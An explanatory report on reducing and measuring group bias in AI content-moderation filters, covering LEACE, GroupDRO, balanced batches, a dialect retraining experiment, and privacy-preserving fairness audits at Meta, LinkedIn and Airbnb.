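Developers can also edit the numbers a filter computes before producing a score. A method called LEACE removes every linear trace of an attribute while changing the numbers as little as possible. A linear trace is one that a probe can find by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results.

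Let h be the list of numbers for a picture, r(h) the edited list, and z the gender label, with 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. LEACE chooses r to

minimize the average of ‖r(h) − h‖², subject to Cov(r(h), z) = 0

The first part is the squared size of the edit. The second requires the edited numbers to have zero covariance with gender, which means each number has the same average for women and men.

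Suppose the filter computes two uncorrelated numbers for each picture. The first averages 3 for women and 1 for men, and the second averages 4 for both. If the training data contain equal numbers of women and men, LEACE sets the first number to 2 for everyone and leaves the second unchanged. The developer needs gender labels to work out this edit but can then apply it to any picture without knowing the gender of the person in it.

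If the first number also measured how much skin was visible, the filter would lose that information too and might miss more nudity. Equal averages can also be the wrong goal. If 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men break the policy, an accurate filter should give the pictures of women a higher average score, and forcing the averages to be equal could make it miss violations.

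The attribute can also remain in combinations of numbers. Suppose each picture of a woman produces either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and each picture of a man produces either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), all equally often. Both numbers average zero for both groups, so LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained in the usual way would give everyone a 50% chance of being a woman. But multiplying the two numbers reveals gender, because the result is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

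After editing a filter to remove an attribute, a developer should try to recover the attribute with a more powerful probe before concluding that it is gone. If the filter has layers after the point of the edit, those later layers may be able to do a calculation similar to the probe's.

### Balanced batches and the worst-off group

A filter can also treat a group badly simply because its training data contain few examples from that group. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples, so a rare group barely affects the result. Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is worst off:

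minimize over θ: the largest Lg(θ) among all groups g

Here θ stands for the filter's adjustable numbers and Lg is the average loss for group g. A simpler remedy is to keep the average loss but draw the same number of examples from each group for every batch, the small set of examples the filter learns from at each step.

Suppose developers train a filter on 990 prompts in standard English and 10 in a dialect. One possible adjustment would make the filter slightly worse on the standard prompts and much better on the dialect ones.

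| Loss | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English prompts | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Dialect prompts | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Average over all prompts (ordinary training) | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| Average of the two groups (balanced batches) | 0.425 | 0.185 |
| Worst group (GroupDRO) | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training would reject this adjustment because the average over all prompts gets worse. Both other methods would accept it.

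### Retraining a filter on dialects

Kim and colleagues compared these methods after finding that the filter NSFW-T blocked far more harmless prompts in some English dialects than in others. They retrained a filter of the same type on their own prompts, varying the share in standard English but not the total number. GroupDRO and balanced batches used 12 groups, one for each combination of six kinds of English and two labels, harmful and harmless. The researchers repeated every setup ten times and averaged the results.

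| Training data | Method | Accuracy for worst-off group | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | Ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% standard English | Balanced batches | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| 99% standard English | Ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 points |
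| Equal shares of all six | Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

(The gap is the average difference between a dialect's false positive rate and that of standard English.)

GroupDRO also used balanced batches, so the comparison separates the effect of the batches from that of the worst-group objective. At 99.5% standard English, the balanced batches accounted for about 97% of GroupDRO's reduction in the gap. The worst-group objective added less than a tenth of a point.

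Even the benefit of balanced batches is uncertain, because results varied so widely between runs that the filter sometimes did well without any remedy and sometimes did badly with one. The gap under ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, about three times the average improvement from balancing.

Adding dialect data helped much more. Raising its share of the training set from 0.5% to 1% nearly eliminated the gap, even with ordinary training. The training set probably contained about 4,150 prompts, so this would be an increase from roughly 20 dialect prompts to roughly 40. Kim and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to collect a fully balanced dataset for marginalized dialects, but their results suggest that full balance may not be necessary.

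A real filter would probably need more than 40 prompts, though. The harmless prompts in this experiment came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky requests, so the two were unusually easy to tell apart. GPT-5.4 wrote all the dialect prompts, so the filter may have learned that model's style rather than how people write.

Within these limits, the fairer filters didn't miss more violations. The share of harmful prompts they caught differed by at most 0.07 points between dialects and standard English, and overall accuracy rose as the gap shrank. But the experiment covered only one text filter, and retraining it wouldn't help tools such as PromptGuard, which rely on CLIP's representation of the prompt.

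Balanced batches and GroupDRO both need a dialect label for each training prompt, but the finished filter doesn't need one for the prompts it checks. The labels describe the text, not the writer's race. A company that rewrites its own prompts in several dialects already knows the labels, so it doesn't have to collect anything about its users.

### Comparing the designs

Developers who remove an attribute from the live filter still need it for testing. A company that adopts a gender-neutral nudity rule has to compare the filter's results on pictures of women and men to check whether it applies the rule evenly, but the company can do this without labeling its users. The figures for the age design come from the invented example above, and those for balanced batches and GroupDRO come from Kim and colleagues' experiment with 99.5% standard English.

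| Design | Attribute needed in training | Attribute needed in testing | Attribute needed in use | Effect | Cost in missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everyone's nipples | None | Gender | None | Not measured | None expected |
| Allow everyone's nipples | None | Gender | None | Not measured | More nonconsensual pictures may stay up |
| Require consent for a real person's likeness, without singling out female body parts | None | Gender | None, but may require identification | Not measured | Misses victims who don't report, if the service waits for reports |
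| Estimate age only for possibly sexual pictures | Age | Age, gender and race | Age | Wrongly flagged adults fall from 250 to 5 | Recall falls from 98% to 93% |
| Penalize swapped identity words | Identity words | Identity words | None | Not measured | May miss insults that depend on the group |
| Remove a linear trace | Gender or other group | Same group | None | Not measured | May lose clues to violations |
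| Balanced batches | Dialect | Dialect | None | False positive gap falls from 5.2 to 3.0 points | None found |
| GroupDRO with balanced batches | Dialect | Dialect | None | False positive gap falls from 5.2 to 2.9 points | None found |

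## Testing a filter for bias without labelling its users

Removing group labels from a filter doesn't guarantee that it treats groups equally, and it can make unequal treatment harder to notice. Filter B, the invented nudity filter without a gender label, wrongly blocks 6% of harmless pictures of women and 2% of harmless pictures of men. If users upload equal numbers of each, an operator that doesn't record gender sees only an overall false positive rate of 4%.

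Meta faced this problem in advertising. Its *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes an effort to stop the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the US and Canada from using inputs that revealed characteristics such as race and sex. The company acknowledged that neutral inputs could still produce unequal results, because people's interests and activity differ.

A company can answer this objection by testing a copy of the filter on pictures of people whose gender it knows. It can then count the errors for each group without ever giving the live filter a gender label. American lending already works somewhat like this. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that credit card and car loan companies can't require applicants to state their race. Regulators therefore estimate applicants' race to look for discrimination, but lenders may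 not use the estimates in their decisions.

This answer works only if the test data stay separate. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that a company may later use such data for something else, and that the risk grows as it holds more data and keeps them longer. A company should therefore start with tests that need little or no data about its users.

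### Paired inputs

A swap test needs no data about real people. To audit an image service, a tester could submit 1,000 pairs of harmless prompts such as "a male nurse at work" and "a female nurse at work." Suppose the filter blocks both versions in 20 pairs, only the female version in 30, only the male version in 10, and neither in 940. Its false positive rate is then 5% for the female prompts and 3% for the male ones.

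Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes help show whether gender matters. If gender made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

The company also has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Hao and colleagues propose setting a maximum difference between the rates of harmful output for matched prompts, and a company could do the same for wrongful blocks. Hao and colleagues also suggest checking whether prompts with non-Western clothing terms produce as many pictures as those with Western terms. That comparison would also count refusals by the image model, which a test of the filter alone would miss.

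Failing a paired test is strong evidence that the attribute affects the filter's decision, but passing one is weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the filter may still react to a proxy such as a bra. The result also depends on which prompts the tester chose, so it doesn't measure the gap between groups of real users.

### Pictures of people who agreed to be tested

Real photographs can reveal problems that paired prompts miss. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes a free collection from Sony AI of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults. The subjects consented and reported their own pronouns, ancestry, age and skin tone, so a company can compare error rates between groups without guessing anyone's group. Many older collections used photographs taken from the web without consent, and *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*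 notes that the owners of some prominent ones have since changed or withdrawn them.

Sony excluded nudity and sexual themes from FHIBE, so any picture a nudity filter blocks is a false positive. FHIBE also has no children, so any "child" label from an age filter is a mistake. Because FHIBE records ages, a company could compare a filter's errors on people of the same age, such as 20-year-olds of African and Asian ancestry.

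FHIBE can't show how much nudity a filter misses, or how often it mistakes teenagers for adults. The screening probably also removed many borderline pictures, which filters most often get wrong. That could matter a lot, since LAION's classifier had very different error rates for women on two sets of photographs.

FHIBE also provides less evidence than its number of photographs suggests, because it has about six pictures of each main subject, and a filter that mistakes a woman for a child in one may do so in all six. Younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented, so a company should report results for each group separately, not just the overall average. Sony's terms forbid training a filter on the pictures, and doing so would make the filter's test results look better than its performance elsewhere.

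### Asking users

A company can also ask its users which group they belong to, but most may not answer. Osoba and colleagues write that about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity in its survey. Those who answer may differ from those who don't. When LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically, it got the direction of the bias right but couldn't reliably estimate its size.

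People may be more willing to answer if the company can't see what they say. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes a one-question survey about race for Instagram users in the United States. The polling company YouGov ran it. The method keeps answers and accounts apart:

1. Each respondent gets a random ID. Meta knows which account it belongs to but not the answer, while the survey company knows the answer but not the account.
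2. The survey company splits each answer into pieces and gives them to different universities. In a simplified version, it could split a 1, meaning "Black," into 512, −340 and −171. The numbers add up to 1, but no university can learn the answer from its own piece.
3. Meta uploads an encrypted result for each random ID, such as whether a classifier flagged that person's post.
4. The universities calculate the total for each group, add a little random noise and return it.

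If a filter wrongly blocked 240 harmless posts by Black respondents, Meta might receive a count of 243. Dividing that count by a similar total for all their harmless posts would give the filter's false positive rate for this group. Human reviewers would still have to decide which posts were harmless.

The noise that protects individuals can hide small groups. An error of 20 hardly changes a total of 240, but it could hide eight wrongful blocks. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* advises organizations that use such methods to consider who remains "not seen" in the data.

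A survey also covers only users, so it could show whether a text filter blocks Black writers more often, but not how a filter treats other people in the photographs users upload.

### Estimating race without storing it

LinkedIn combines its survey with race estimates from BISG, which uses surnames and locations. One team calculates race probabilities, and another holds the results of the system being tested. They exchange only encrypted data, decrypt only group totals, and delete the individual records. LinkedIn also changes about 5% of the survey answers at random, so nobody can be certain that a particular answer is the one the person gave.

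The method doesn't assign anyone to a single race. Instead, each person counts partly toward every group. For a filter, the calculation would be:

false positive rate for a group = sum of probabilities for wrongly blocked items / sum of probabilities for all harmless items

If the filter wrongly blocked a post by Alicia Freeman from the earlier BISG example, the post would add 0.60 to the numerator for white users and 0.38 to the numerator for Black users.

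Osoba and colleagues found no significant racial gaps in two LinkedIn ranking systems. But LinkedIn reports a gap only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this rule requires a difference about 40% larger than a standard test does.

In one of the two tests, every group also scored below 80% of the figure for the whole test population. The groups can't all be below their own average, so the people LinkedIn measured must have differed from the rest of the test population. LinkedIn had left out people outside the United States and in some states with stricter privacy laws.

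Airbnb rejected BISG as too inaccurate for measuring how often hosts accepted guests of different races. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* that the company's Project Lighthouse uses perceived race instead. Airbnb removes account IDs from booking records and makes each record identical to several others. It sends guests' first names and profile photographs to an outside partner in a file that Airbnb can't decrypt. People at the partner, not software, judge each guest's race. Airbnb then adds these judgments to the anonymous records, changing some at random where everyone in a set of identical records has the same perceived race.

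In simulations, this privacy protection increased the smallest change Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%, though larger samples could offset this. Perceived race is a suitable measure for Airbnb because hosts react to what they see. It could also suit an image filter, with the partner labelling the person depicted instead of the user, but strangers would then have to look at private uploads.

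Using an outside partner could also be a legal problem in the EU, because Article 4a of the AI Act bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, as DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Osoba and colleagues point out that the EU has no shared list of ethnic groups like the one the US government uses, which better encryption can't fix.

### How wrong labels distort a gap

Even random labeling errors can make a filter look fairer than it is. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 harmless pictures, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of group A's and 4% of group B's. An audit then assigns a random 20% of the pictures to the wrong group.

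| | Really group A | Really group B | Wrongly blocked | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 800 + 80 = 880 | 8.8% |
| Labeled B | 2,000 | 8,000 | 200 + 320 = 520 | 5.2% |

The true gap is 6 percentage points, but the audit finds only 3.6. For groups of equal size:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2 × share of labels swapped)

A company that knows how many labels are wrong can reverse this calculation to recover the true gap of 6 points (3.6 / 0.6 = 6). The distortion is worse when one group is small. If group A made up only 10% of the pictures, most of those labeled A would belong to group B, and the measured gap would shrink to 1.7 points.

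Errors that aren't random can instead exaggerate a gap. Suppose 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair, and the audit software labels everyone with long hair a woman. It again gets 20% of people wrong. The filter also reacts to hair, and wrongly blocks 10% of pictures of people with long hair and 2% of the others. The true rates of wrongful blocking are 8.4% for women and 3.6% for men, a gap of 4.8 points. The audit reports 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points, because it counts short-haired women as men and long-haired men as women.

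Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in lending. In their example, 70 members of group A and 30 of group B live in a rich neighborhood, and the numbers are reversed in a poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An audit that assigns everyone to their neighborhood's majority group gives rates of 100% for A and 0% for B.

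Counting each person partly toward both groups, as LinkedIn does, would give the correct gap of 40 points here, but it doesn't always work. On about 17 million real mortgage applications, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each person a single race based on location exaggerated racial gaps, while counting people partly toward each race by probability understated them.

The result also depended on how confident the model had to be before it assigned a race. Raising this threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of excluded applications from 6.5% to 63% and tended to exaggerate the gaps more. Meta has used a 50% threshold with BISG to check its ad system, according to an outside reviewer's report on the Department of Justice website.

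Better statistics can't fully solve this problem, because the necessary information may be missing. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B live in one neighborhood, each uploads a harmless picture, and the filter blocks ten of the pictures. If the company knows only where people live, the blocked pictures could all belong to group A or all to group B, so the gap in block rates could be anywhere from 20 percentage points against A to 20 points against B.

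*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that proxies for a protected attribute can generally establish only a range for the gap between groups. When the researchers used location and income to estimate racial gaps in mortgage approvals, the ranges were wide and included zero. In a medical example, genetic data narrowed the range enough to show that a dosing program more often failed to recognize Asian patients who needed a high dose. A company that relies on inferred labels should therefore publish the whole range, not just its best estimate.

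### What an operator could publish

Airbnb shows that a company can publish results by group without identifying anyone. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*, guests perceived as Black successfully booked 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Airbnb based the 2021 figures on a sample of 750,000 reservation requests.

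The operator of a nudity filter could publish a similar table. These numbers are invented:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test pictures | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | 240 (6%) | 80 (2%) |
| Violating test pictures | 500 | 500 |
| Missed | 50 (10%) | 40 (8%) |
| Sample of blocks in live use | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 200 | 50 |
| Reversed on appeal | 100 | 40 |

Readers need the sample sizes to judge which gaps to take seriously. Here, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in wrongful blocks but could easily explain the difference in misses. The operator should also say which version of the filter it tested, where the pictures came from, and whether the people in them reported their own gender or someone else judged it.

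An operator might worry that publishing misses by group would show abusers whom the filter protects least. The operator could reduce that risk by fixing any large gap before publishing the details.

Appeal data need to include the numbers of blocks, appeals and reversals, because a single percentage can mislead. In this example, reviewers reversed 10% of all sampled blocks for pictures of women and 4% for pictures of men. Among the blocks that users appealed, they reversed 50% for women and 80% for men, which on its own might suggest that the filter was harder on men. Both comparisons leave out mistakes that nobody appealed, including many that affected people pictured in someone else's upload.
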